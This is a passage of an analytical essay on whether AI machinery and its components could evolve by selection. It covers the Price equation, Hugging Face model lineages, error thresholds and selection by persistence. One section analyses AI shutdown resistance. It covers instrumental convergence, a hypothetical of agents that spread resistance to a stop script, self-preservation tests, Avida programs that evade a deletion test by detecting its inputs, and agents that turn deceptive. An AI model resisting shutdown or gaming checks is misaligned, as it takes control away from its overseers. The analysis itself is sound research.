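Nettle, a behavioural scientist, shows the same thing in a simulation of 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Learners prefer to copy virtuosos with complicated songs, but they forget some details and replace them with simpler ones. The songs become steadily simpler despite selection for complexity. In two other versions, where learners prefer simple songs or choose their teachers at random, average complexity falls in almost the same way. A steady trend is therefore poor evidence of selection. In living things the transmission term is usually close to zero, because the machinery that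 copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA does. The content of a song does affect how people pass it on, and engineers are influenced even more by what their code and hardware do.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses "Darwinian" for selection among existing models and "Lamarckian" for learned improvements that later models inherit. Lamarckian change belongs to the transmission term. If most change in machinery is Lamarckian, the people or systems doing the redesign have considerable control over its direction and can cancel a small selective advantage each time they issue a new version.

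They may also not want to cancel it. In Landry's corrosion example, engineers tired of maintenance redesign parts to last longer, so both terms have the same sign. The transmission term also includes the unintended side effects of redesign. The Price equation therefore allows for Landry and Ellen's conclusion, but it does not support their claim that selection must eventually prevail. That depends on the size of the two terms over many generations, and the equation cannot predict either of them. As Nettle points out, it is true by definition and only divides up a change that has already happened.

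The Price equation still requires someone to know which components descend from which. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) lets parenthood be a matter of degree, so a program could descend mostly from one predecessor and slightly from several others. This makes the calculation possible in principle for code with mixed ancestry, though someone would still have to decide how much each parent counted.

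### Model families on Hugging Face

The best evidence on real lineages comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses records of the 1.86 million models on the site to draw family trees, based on the tags that link a fine-tuned model to its parent. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 18 children. Only two of them had children of their own, and the family grew to 147 models over five generations. Some lineages on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

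The researchers measured resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, which are short records of details such as licence, language and task. Models from the same family were more alike than models drawn at random, and resemblance generally declined with distance in the family tree. By this measure, the models satisfy Lewontin's heredity condition.

Siblings, however, were more alike than parents and children, whereas random copying errors would make them less alike. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each child changes ten at random. A child shares 90 traits with its parent, but two siblings share only about 81. If each child instead makes the same eight changes as its siblings and two random changes of its own, it still shares 90 traits with its parent but shares about 96 with a sibling. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations on Hugging Face are fast and tend to go in particular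 directions.

Among 320,065 parent-child pairs of models, 14.98 percent had different licences, and the stated task changed in 23 percent of cases. The 20 most common licences can be ordered so that 84 percent of the changes go in the same direction. Licences drifted from restrictive commercial ones toward permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Child models also tended to drop other languages in favour of English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

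Laufer and colleagues suggest that market and other environmental pressures explain these trends. They may be right, but the changes they measured occur between parent and child models, so they belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. Selection would require models with permissive licences to have more descendants than other models, and a drift from parent to child does not show this.

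The metadata is also an imperfect record of a model, since a developer can change the licence without touching the weights, or change the model's behaviour completely without editing the metadata. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from the tag that names their parent, which siblings share and the parent lacks. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) notes that the site keeps models under version control, so several people can keep changing a model after its release.

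The experiments by Itzhak and colleagues are better evidence that behaviour is heritable, while the Hugging Face study is better evidence that descent is common and that most redesign is not random. Together they make premise 2 quite plausible for model weights, but they provide no evidence about chips or production lines.

### The error threshold

Copying has to be accurate enough for improvements to build on one another. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate. Suppose the best variant leaves σ copies for every one that its average competitor leaves. It is L symbols long, and each symbol has a chance u of going wrong whenever something copies it. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, so the variant can maintain itself only if

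σ(1 − u)^L > 1

When u is small, L must therefore be less than about ln(σ)/u. Beyond this limit, called the error threshold, errors destroy the best variant faster than selection multiplies it. The population then becomes a collection of damaged versions, and selection cannot accumulate improvements.

If a program of 1,000 lines leaves twice as many copies as its competitors, it can tolerate an error rate of about 7 in 10,000 per line. A program of 100,000 lines with the same advantage can tolerate only about 7 in a million. Longer instructions need more accurate copying, so this limit on errors matters for complicated organisms. Boudry and Friederich report that the initial error rate in copying DNA is about 1 in 100,000 letters, and that proofreading and repair generally reduce it to no more than 1 in 10 billion.

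Digital copying is nowhere near the limit. A 100-gigabyte file contains 800 billion bits. If copying flipped one bit in every thousand trillion, fewer than one copy in a thousand would contain an error, even without checksums. Copying this accurate would leave almost no variation for selection to act on if engineers and training did not keep supplying new variants.

The threshold is also looser for things that last. While the new cooling module is rare, five machines break down each month for every 100 running it, and the robots make about 10.6 new copies of the module. The module will therefore spread if more than about 47 percent of those copies work. It can tolerate so many failed copies because 95 percent of its machines keep working through the month and don't need to be copied.

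Training one model on another's output is a much less accurate kind of copying. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, models it as genetic drift, the random loss of variants in a small population. The new model learns from a finite sample of the old one's output and loses any ability that happens to be missing from the sample. With 200 samples per generation, Gilestro's formula implies that diversity halves in about 138 generations. Real networks can lose diversity much faster. One image generator went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations of training on its own output, while another that received about 10 percent real data each generation kept all thirty.

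Drift differs from Eigen's threshold because it removes variants by chance even when every item is copied correctly. But it can similarly eliminate a rare improvement before selection has had time to multiply it. Gilestro also finds that, in his simplest model, adding ten real samples per generation preserves 95 percent of the diversity, however large the rest of the training set is.

An AI that deliberately designs its successor might pass on very little of its own design. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) compares changes to AI architectures with mutations in organisms from viruses to humans, and reports that in both, the better optimised a system is, the larger the share of changes that make it worse. Carelessly redesigning a good component would therefore usually make it worse.

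*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line gets. That allocation is a program's fitness. Without further assumptions, fitness need not increase and can fall to zero. But Harris proves that the population concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which begins a line of descendants just like itself. In this model, selection can accumulate improvements despite drastic redesign, as long as some of the copying stays faithful. Faithful copying is easy in software, though an old version that nobody runs would not count as a continuing line.

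Inaccurate copying also affects which designs succeed. Harris describes a result from biology, "survival of the flattest", in which a design that still works after many small changes can beat one with higher peak fitness that the same changes ruin. Applying his formula to ten traits, with mutations about a third as wide as the fitter design's tolerance, a design with half the peak fitness but ten times the tolerance would grow about twice as fast as the fitter one. In factories with poor quality control, selection might therefore favour parts that work even when badly made over parts that perform better only when made correctly.

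### Whether a single AI is a population

Natural selection changes the mix of variants in a population, so it is hard to see how it could act on a single AI that runs every mine, factory and data centre and has no rivals. The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes today's large language models as showing "persistence without descent", because developers keep retraining and updating them but the models do not reproduce. On his account this kind of change is not Darwinian. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats each trained model as an organism and its successors as offspring. That description seems to fit the branching families of models on Hugging Face better, while Rainey's seems better for a single service under continual revision, which a unified AI would more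 closely resemble.

Ellen's argument avoids the objection by treating the components as the population. Parts of a unified whole can still evolve. A human body is a single organism, but its cells vary and divide, and a line of cells that divides too readily becomes a cancer. Rainey discusses cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that have spread from animal to animal and kept evolving long after the first host died.

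Most cells that divide pass their own genes, including mutations, directly to their daughters. Mature human red blood cells have no nucleus and cannot divide, so the body makes new ones from stem cells in the bone marrow. Red cells vary and wear out, but even a long-lived one leaves no descendants. The same is true of chips, and a unified AI could make it true of much of its software by installing every module from one master copy. That copy could still change, but each version would replace the last, so there would be no rival versions running at the same time for selection to act on.

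A drawback of this arrangement is that machines in a desert and on the seabed could not keep what they had learned about local conditions. If the AI let them keep this knowledge and share it with their neighbours, it would again have a population of components. The AI would also have such a population if it improved its parts by trying many variants and copying the best, although it would then choose what counted as best.

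Even a single model can be treated as containing a population. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treat the model's possible answers as the members. Each step of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers, makes some answers more likely and others less likely. The average of any trait of the answers then changes exactly as the Price equation requires. This result is useful for understanding training, but it also shows how easily the equation is satisfied, since it holds for answers, which do not wear out or need spare parts. The claim that a unified AI contains a population therefore means very little unless its components also pass their differences on to copies.

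The comparison with cancer supports Landry and Ellen's argument in one respect. Animals have good defences against cancer partly because, over millions of years, those with poor defences left fewer offspring. A single AI would not have been through that process, so it would have to design its defences correctly in advance. If they failed, no competitor with better defences could take its place.

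## Selection among things that last or are rebuilt but do not reproduce

Premise 3 is that some variants persist, or have more successors, because of their effects. Most hardware, such as a vacuum pump in a chip factory, has no offspring, so for hardware the premise depends on whether a population of parts can evolve just because some of them last longer.

### Four ways to replace a pump

Suppose a factory runs 1,000 pumps of design A, which last ten years on average, and 1,000 of design B, which last five. If a pump's chance of failing does not change with age, a fraction e^(−t/10) of the original A pumps and e^(−t/5) of the original B pumps are still running after *t* years.

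If nobody replaces the failed pumps, about 368 of part A and 135 of part B are left after ten years. A's share has risen from 50 to 73 percent, though both counts have fallen. After 46 years its share is 99 percent, but only about ten pumps still run.

If the factory instead orders 150 of each pump every year, the number in service settles at the yearly orders times the average life, which is 1,500 for A and 750 for B. A's share therefore stops at 67 percent. It would return to that level even if a fire destroyed every B pump, since the orders do not depend on which pumps have lasted.

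A factory could also order A and B in proportion to the pumps it has installed, buying enough to keep 2,000 in service. A's share then rises to 73 percent after ten years and 99 percent after about 46, just as it would without replacements. Proportional orders keep the population from dying out but do not change the ratio of A to B. Failures raise that ratio by about 10.5 percent a year.

Many maintenance departments instead replace a failed part with the same model, because they know it fits. The factory then buys about 100 A pumps and 200 B pumps a year. Part B has twice as many successors as part A because it fails twice as often, but each design stays at 50 percent of the installed pumps indefinitely.

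Persistence can therefore change the mix permanently, but only if the parts that survive affect which parts come next. *From episodes to populations* describes such a link in general terms, with lifetimes determining which patterns are common and common patterns being more likely to take part in whatever happens next. A company would create the same link if it built a second factory by copying the first with its current mix of pumps, but not if it only replaced each failed pump with another of the same type.

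### Whether selection requires reproduction

Biologists have usually thought that natural selection needs more than persistence or rebuilding. Richard Dawkins argued that it requires replicators, things that copy themselves, while other accounts require only reproduction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*. In reproduction, a parent influences its offspring in a way that other members of the population do not. Lewontin's heredity condition assumes this, because it compares offspring with their parents.

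One reason for the requirement is that things that only survive eventually run out. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* raises the worry that selection without copying may only be sorting by stability. Such sorting can remove existing variants but cannot add new ones, so variation can only fall, as it did with the pumps that nobody replaced.

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard (2008) challenged the standard view in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, proposing to assess fitness by how long lineages persist. One of his examples is the quaking aspen, a tree whose roots send up new trunks. A single plant can look like a forest and be thousands of years old, and the largest is thought to cover more than 100 acres. Such a plant succeeds by growing and lasting, with little need for seeds.

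Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, agrees with Bouchard's conclusion but not with this argument for it. If the trunks vary and pass on their differences to new trunks, the trunks are reproducing, even if the plant is not. If nothing in a population reproduces or gets replaced, the population will probably die out before improvements can accumulate.

Papale's own account draws on Charbonneau's *Populations without Reproduction* (2014), which separates two things that reproduction does for a population. Reproduction supplies new members, and it preserves the changes that selection has made to the mix of variants. Other processes could do either job. According to Papale, a population can undergo selection if its members differ in ways that affect their success and if it has *memory*, meaning that its mix of variants is stable over time. For selection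 to produce adaptations, the population must also renew its members. Unlike heredity, which relates parents to offspring, memory is a property of the whole population, so a population can have it even if none of its members has a parent.

Defining memory as stability causes a problem, however, because the factory that replaces pumps like for like has a perfectly stable mix even though its repairs undo everything that selection does. Charbonneau defines memory as the retention of *changes* in the mix from one generation to the next. This handles the case better, since it counts proportional ordering as memory but not like-for-like repair.

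Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, give the most detailed reply. They note that defenders of the standard view generally accept a weak form of selection through persistence alone, but dispute that anything without lines of descent can evolve complex adaptations, such as eyes, which require many improvements in a row. Zhang and Li examine the biological examples that Charbonneau and Papale offer and find none that qualifies.

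One of these is a thought experiment that closely resembles ordering pumps. A researcher makes a population of bacteria that cannot reproduce, adds a poison, counts the survivors of each strain, and makes a new population in the same proportions. After enough rounds, the most resistant strain dominates. Zhang and Li object that the later bacteria did not evolve from the earlier ones, because the researcher made each batch from scratch. They compare the population to someone who appears to swim well only because people underwater are moving her arms and legs.

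This objection is stronger today, when people place the orders and can change the rule, than it is against self-sufficient machinery. Such machinery includes its own factories and ordering systems, so whatever keeps the spreadsheet is part of the thing that is supposed to be evolving. Zhang and Li also limit their conclusion to biology and leave open whether cultural evolution requires lines of descent.

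Papale discusses a model in which each new animal picks up microbes at random from a common pool, so the combination of animal and microbes has no particular parent. Zhang and Li reply that the combination is a poor candidate for selection, because a mutation that kills the animal need not kill its microbes, which can live elsewhere. Servers that technicians assemble from salvaged parts are similar. A drive from a dead server can work for years in another one, so sorting by persistence would be much more effective for drives than for servers. That fits Ellen's decision to focus on components.

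### Minerals, stars and a moon of Saturn

Some scientists think selection for persistence extends far beyond life. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues, 2023) compares living things with minerals and stars. About 20 minerals condensed around ageing stars before there were planets, and mineralogists have catalogued more than 5,900 on Earth. In all three kinds of system, many components combine in a huge number of ways, and some combinations last longer than others.

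The paper distinguishes three sources of selection. *Static persistence* favours things that resist decay, such as a crystal. *Dynamic persistence* favours processes that keep themselves going by using energy, such as a star or an organism. The third source favours systems that keep inventing new functions. Wong and colleagues then propose a law: if many configurations of a system undergo selection for some function, the system's "functional information" will increase. They measure it as

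I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

where F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the function at least as well as E. Suppose one possible pump design in 1,000 lasts ten years and one in a million lasts twenty. Lasting ten years then takes about 10 bits of functional information, and lasting twenty takes about 20. A factory that moved from ten-year pumps to twenty-year pumps would have gained about 10 bits.

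Applying the formula requires knowing how well every possible configuration would work, which Wong and colleagues admit is not feasible for most complex evolving systems. They also report that biologists have objected to the idea of mineral evolution, arguing that minerals cannot evolve. They reply that Darwinian evolution is one case of a more general process. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases*, which adopts their framework, warns that the word "function" may mislead.

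A more serious weakness here is that the law assumes selection is already under way. It adds little to the observation that selecting for something tends to produce more of it, and it does not predict which function will prevail or how fast. Things can also last without growing. A chip sealed in a vault would probably outlast the same chip in a busy server, so selection for static persistence alone would favour hardware that did nothing. Landry and Ellen's argument depends on dynamic persistence, in which parts survive because of what they do. Wong and colleagues think life is open-ended in a way that stars and minerals are not, so their non-living examples are a poor guide to machinery that is supposed to keep changing indefinitely.

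Their account of Saturn's moon Titan comes closer. Sunlight turns methane in Titan's atmosphere into haze, which absorbs sunlight and creates a warm layer. This layer suppresses mixing, so hydrocarbons are trapped at a height where they form more haze. The haze therefore helps maintain the conditions that produce it, although nothing on Titan has any aim.

This is feedback, but it is harder to see selection in it, because there is only one Titan. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept that things that do not reproduce can undergo selection by persistence, but only in a population whose members differ. With a single case, nobody could tell whether it had lasted because of some trait or by luck. They compare this to tossing a coin biased towards heads once, seeing it land heads, and asking whether the bias or chance was responsible.

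### Units that change their surroundings

Parts can also affect what comes after them by changing their surroundings. Biologists call it *niche construction* when members of a population make lasting changes to their surroundings that affect which members come next. Beavers are the standard example, because young beavers inherit the dam as well as their parents' genes. But because beavers also reproduce, the example does not show whether changes to surroundings could have this effect without reproduction.

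Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, built a simulation with two types of unit, called shapers and rivals here (A and B respectively in the paper). The local environment produces both types at random, and no unit produces another. Each type has three properties: how often the environment initially produces it, how quickly it decays, and how much it changes the environment.

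Each new unit makes the environment more likely to produce units of the same type in future. These effects add up and do not fade. At regular intervals an extinction removes every unit but leaves the changes to the environment, so the earlier units affect the next ones only through those changes. In most of the simulations the two types also share a limited stock of resources, so making more of one means making fewer of the other.

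In the first simulations, the rivals started with twice the shapers' rate of production, and an extinction removed every unit after every two production steps. When only the shapers changed the environment and resources were unlimited, they made up 83 percent of the population after two extinctions. When the rivals also changed it, but half as strongly, they led at first. If resources were also limited, the shapers took more than a dozen extinctions to reach a similar share.

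Papale and colleagues next set niche construction against persistence. Both types now had the same starting rate of production, but the rivals lasted 20 steps and the shapers ten, and 50 steps passed between extinctions. The results depended on how strongly each type changed its surroundings:

- When neither type changed the environment, the rivals dominated after every extinction. This is like ordering equal numbers of two pumps when one lasts twice as long.
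- When only the shapers changed it, they quickly took over despite their shorter lives.
- When both types changed it and the shapers did so twice as strongly, the two settled at similar numbers.
- When the shapers' effect was doubled again, they dominated even before the first extinction.

The last set of simulations used a ten-by-ten grid of small environments with opposite edges joined. At the start, only one environment produced shapers. Extinctions came every 20 steps, and each unit had a 1 percent chance of moving to a neighbouring environment instead of disappearing. A shaper that moved made its new environment more likely to produce shapers. The rivals again lasted twice as long but had no effect on their surroundings. The shapers dominated the whole grid after 20 extinctions and had almost completely replaced the rivals after 35.

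Persistence alone could not produce these results, because a population that loses every member retains no trace of which members lasted longest. The results also fit the substrate-needs hypothesis in one respect, since nothing in the simulation has a goal. Papale and colleagues suggest that corporations and social institutions may form populations that evolve in this way, but a simulation cannot show that they do. Before this simulation appeared, Zhang and Li complained that critics of the standard view rely on imaginary populations and do not explain how the important features would arise in nature.

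### From the simulation to Ellen's claim

The shapers in the simulation spread as Ellen expects components to spread, through side effects that lead to more of their own kind. Ellen also thinks evolution can store information in lasting effects outside an organism, and the simulation shows how that could work.

Hardware can leave such a record too. Suppose most of a factory's pumps have round connectors, so the factory installs round pipe fittings and stocks tools for them. If a flood ruined every pump, the factory would probably buy pumps with round connectors again, even if pumps with square connectors lasted longer. Railways are a real example, since new trains would have to fit the old track even if a country scrapped all its existing trains at once.

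In the simulation, though, each unit's effect favours its own type because the programmers wrote it that way. Many useful side effects in a factory would be less selective. The round connector spreads because it makes things harder for square ones, but a controller that steadied the electricity supply would help rival controllers as much as its own kind, so it might never become more common, however much the machinery benefited.

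Zhang and Li raise a similar objection to one of Charbonneau's biological examples. Prions are misfolded proteins that make normal proteins misfold the same way. Charbonneau imagined prions that do this indirectly, by disabling the molecules that help other proteins fold correctly. But a protein can misfold in many ways, and only a few of them produce a prion, so the imagined prions would cause more misfolding but not necessarily more prions of their own kind. Likewise, a component that made manufacturing easier in general would not necessarily lead to more components like itself.

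Effects on the surroundings also fade in reality. Fittings corrode, and a planner can remove them. Papale and colleagues list the rate at which the altered environment decays as a subject for future work. This rate matters here because if a factory replaced its fittings more often than its pumps, the fittings would be a poor record of which pumps had been common.

A further difficulty is that Ellen's conclusion concerns the machinery as a whole, while selection among components need not benefit the whole. Critics long ago raised the same objection to the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life on Earth regulates the planet's conditions for its own benefit. As Hermida and Okasha explain, selection among organisms favours whatever helps those organisms, whether or not it helps the biosphere. Similarly, a pump that leaked a vapour harmful to rival pumps might spread through a factory even if the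 vapour also ruined the chips. Selection among components could then make conditions worse for the machinery that produces them.

Ellen could reply that factories with such pumps would close and others would replace them. This is reasonable if there are many factories, if they differ, and if new ones resemble those that stayed open. Selection among factories could then oppose selection among pumps. If there were only a single, fully connected production system, no other system could replace it, and it might break down. A breakdown could be welcome or disastrous for the people living nearby, depending on how much they relied on the system.

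### A changed mix and a new adaptation

Papale and colleagues state that no new variation arises in their simulation, which has only the two types present at the start, shapers and rivals. The simulation can show one type replacing the other, but not a shaper becoming better at shaping.

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes *distribution explanations*, which account for changes in how common existing variants are, from *origin explanations*, which account for how a new and complicated trait came to exist. Selection helps produce such traits by making a useful variant common, which gives the next useful change many more chances to occur in something that already has the first.

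Suppose a pump would run without oil if its design had two changes, and each change appears by accident in one of every 1,000 pumps ordered. The factory orders 200 pumps a year. If new orders never kept earlier changes, both would have to appear in the same pump, which would happen about once in 5,000 years. Now suppose the first change doubles a pump's life from five years to ten, and the factory orders each version in proportion to the number installed. This first change would appear within about five years. Ignoring random variation, it would spread from one pump in 2,000 to 99 percent of them in about 122 years, and the second change would appear in one of these pumps about five years later. The oil-free pump would arrive after roughly 130 years instead of 5,000.

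A change in the mix is enough to support the modest claim that, among the components machinery already has, those whose effects favour their own kind will become more common. This could harm people if some existing components were already dangerous. But the process would stop once the most favoured variants had taken over. In the pump example, almost no variation would be left after 46 years.

Landry and Ellen claim much more than this. Ellen writes of an expanding set of needs, and both expect the machinery to keep changing the planet until people cannot live on it. That requires new traits that build on earlier ones, so their hypothesis needs to explain how those traits arise. Hermida and Okasha hold that, without reproduction, selection can explain why a trait spreads or remains but not how it arose. If so, the new traits would have to come from some other process.

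Machinery has such a process, since engineers and learning systems constantly supply new designs. However, they do not work at random, which complicates the comparison with evolution. If the engineers chose each improvement for their own reasons, the oil-free pump would exist because they wanted it, and selection would have contributed little. Selection would matter more if they produced many variants without knowing which would last, then copied those still running.

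In *From survivors to replicators*, Bourrat (2014) models populations that begin with neither reproduction nor heredity but can acquire both through selection. Reproduction would then be a product of evolution, and machinery that at first only lasted might come to copy itself. But Papale points out that, in Bourrat's account, a population of mere survivors will usually die out before this happens. A factory that kept ordering pumps would avoid this problem, because its population of pumps would not shrink in the meantime.

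How a factory stores information about its past also limits which improvements it can accumulate. Round fittings on a pipe show that round connectors were common, but they hold no information about a slightly better seal inside the pump. To keep that improvement, the factory needs a design file that it can copy and revise, and Zhang and Li could fairly count such files as reproducing.

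## How traits spread when no system aims at them

Premise 3 is also a claim about causes. Long-lasting pumps could become more common in a factory because they last, as the hypothesis requires, or because an engineer read the maintenance records and ordered more of them. The clearest evidence for the hypothesis would be a trait that spread because of its effects while nothing involved was aiming at it. Experiments with small programs have produced such traits since the early 1990s, and an experiment with language models produced one in October 2026.

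### Needs and goals

A component's needs are the conditions without which it would cease to exist. A goal is an outcome that a system represents and plans for. Checkmate is a goal for a chess program but not a need, because the program would keep running even if it lost every game. A need can also become a goal. Chips need dry air, for example, and an AI that knew this could plan to provide it.

Nobody disputes that machinery has needs, but Ellen claims, more controversially, that these needs can shape what machinery does without ever becoming goals. A need cannot do this by itself, since needing dry air does not make the air dry. But suppose one kind of power supply runs hot and happens to dry the air in the cabinet around it. Chips in those cabinets corrode less, so the cabinets stay in service longer. If technicians set up each new cabinet like one that is still working, the hot power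 supplies will spread. The machinery will then meet its need for dry air better than before, although nothing in it represents that need.

### Two causes of resistance to shutdown

Planning and selection could both produce machines that resist being switched off. An agent that has to finish a report by Friday might read that its operator will shut it down on Thursday, predict that it will miss the deadline, and cancel the shutdown. This is instrumental convergence. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) notes that researchers have explained shutdown avoidance in language models this way, without assuming that the models are self-aware.

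Selection could spread resistance to shutdown without any prediction. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that file invoices. Each night a script picks 10 percent of them at random and orders them to stop, to free memory. Ten of the agents run a version that saves its work before stopping, a feature somebody added to avoid losing invoices. Saving takes two minutes, but the script cancels the order for any agent still running after one minute. In the morning, the company replaces the stopped agents by copying randomly chosen agents that are still running. The ratio of slow savers to other agents grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, every night, so slow savers make up half the population after 44 nights. By then the script fails to stop half of the agents it picks.

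Language models could also have picked up the trait from human writing, in which people usually try to stay alive. A model could repeat that pattern without planning anything and without having outlasted any rivals.

Several observations would help to tell planning and selection apart:

- Planning requires a system that can predict the results of its actions. If very simple programs resist removal, something else is responsible.
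- A planner has to know that a shutdown is coming. Hiding this information should end the resistance if planning causes it, but the slow savers would be unaffected.
- A planner can resist the first time anyone tries to switch it off. Selection needs rounds of removal and copying, so the trait should start out rare and become more common.
- If shutting down would help complete the task, a planner should comply. A slow saver would still take its two minutes.
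- If the company deleted agents at random, whether or not they obeyed the script, slow savers would lose their advantage and stop spreading. A planner would still have a reason to resist.

These tests can give mixed results, because selection might favour agents that plan to survive. The trait would then have both causes.

Experiments on today's language models do little to show whether self-preserving behaviour comes from instrumental reasoning or from selection. Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in scenarios where they faced imminent shutdown, and found self-preserving behaviour. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that the scenarios made a harmful action the only way to preserve the model's goal, and that some models reasoned about their value to the organisation instead of their own survival. It concludes that such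 tests cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenario triggers. The tests are even weaker evidence of selection, because the models had information about the shutdown and no one copied the ones that resisted it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, includes one that is closer to what Landry and Ellen describe. It concerns Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and mutate. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he had the system test each mutant in isolation and delete any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs, and that the surviving programs stopped copying themselves when they received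 those inputs. They therefore passed the test while copying themselves quickly everywhere else.

These programs avoided removal although they were far too simple to represent a test or predict its result. The trait spread because the test deleted mutants that lacked it. However, Ofria had built both the test and the copying process.

### A market of arithmetic agents

Language models are much more capable than Avida's programs, so an experiment on selection has to keep them from planning for whatever it rewards. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) withheld the rules from the agents to prevent this. Each run had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one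 product from the other.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and let them use tokens for free. The other charged one unit per output token and had no fines. If an agent's balance fell below zero, the experiment deleted it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and had the same model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation" for a new agent. Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model how payment worked, and the agents had no memory and never learned whether their answers were right. So although every agent needed to stay solvent to avoid deletion, none had solvency as a goal.

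Most agents had to change to survive for long. In the first round, they averaged about 37 percent accuracy and about 310 tokens per problem. An agent that stayed at those averages would have lost a little over 200 units a round in either market and gone bankrupt in the fifth round. To last indefinitely, it had to be right 80 percent of the time in the first market or use no more than 100 tokens per problem in the second.

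Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition with no money. In each round, they deleted two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times, and the table gives the averages, including how many of the 20 founding agents still had descendants at the end and what share of the final population came from the most successful founder.

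| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens, first to last round | Founders with descendants | Largest founder's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The prompts show how behaviour changed. Late prompts in the market with fines told agents to work step by step and check their calculations. In the market that charged for tokens, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and another told the agent not to write a single word.

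Accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, where there was no selection. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance, but the model may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. This effect would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. Accuracy rose by 57 points in the market with fines, so rewriting might explain about half of that gain. It cannot explain the collapse in accuracy in the other market, because rewriting, if anything, raised accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception is the rise in token use in the market with fines, which did not differ significantly from the neutral condition.

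The family trees support this. The market that charged for tokens replaced an average of 1.99 agents a round, almost exactly as many as the neutral condition. But in eight of its ten runs, the entire final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. Random deletion also eliminates families, but in this experiment it eliminated them much more slowly.

Earlier experiments left more room for strategy. Pilgrim and colleagues describe one by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents played a game about donating, and the best half survived into the next generation. Those agents knew the rules and wrote strategies using advice from survivors. The experiment also had no neutral condition, so bias in how strategies changed between generations could have produced some of the results. In another experiment, by Ying and colleagues (2026), agents bidding for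 contracts became deceptive by reflecting on their results and rewriting their own instructions.

The market experiment is therefore good evidence that traits can spread among capable AI agents without any agent aiming at them. But people designed the market, wrote the code that copied agents and deleted those with negative balances, and maintained the servers. Agents left behind only their prompts, so the experiment did not test Ellen's idea that components spread by changing their surroundings. Pilgrim and colleagues also used only one model and one kind of problem, and they adjusted some settings in a pilot.

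The market also had no customers, and real customers would not keep paying for a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where someone checks the work, but they add that in some domains people cannot or do not check it.

### Correlated traits

The second market put no price on accuracy, but accuracy still collapsed because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, so a change in one tends to bring a change in the other. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so the link did not depend on selection.

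Suppose one agent uses 150 tokens and gets 10 percent of its answers right, and another uses 450 tokens and gets 90 percent right. If the agent that uses fewer tokens leaves three exact copies and the other leaves one, average token use falls from 300 to 225 and average accuracy falls from 50 to 30 percent. In the Price equation for accuracy, the selection term is −20 percentage points, even though accuracy did not affect how many copies each agent left.

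A component might therefore become more common because it lasts, and also spread a property that harms people and does nothing for the component. When the cooling module turned away heavy jobs, the lost work was a by-product of this kind. Traits that spread this way can also benefit people. In the market with fines, agents that explained themselves at length became more common, and such agents are probably easier to check.

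A correlation can disappear when the agents' design changes. If the agents had had a calculator, they could have answered accurately with few tokens, and charging for tokens might have done little harm. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a correlation that researchers already understood. They expect others to be harder to predict, which is plausible, but their experiment does not show how common harmful correlations are.

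### Programs that copy themselves

Pilgrim and colleagues supplied the copying, but in older experiments programs copied themselves. The best-known is Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that did nothing but copy itself, and put it in a memory that held 60,000 instructions. The copies sometimes contained errors. Once the memory was about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly the older ones and those that made errors.

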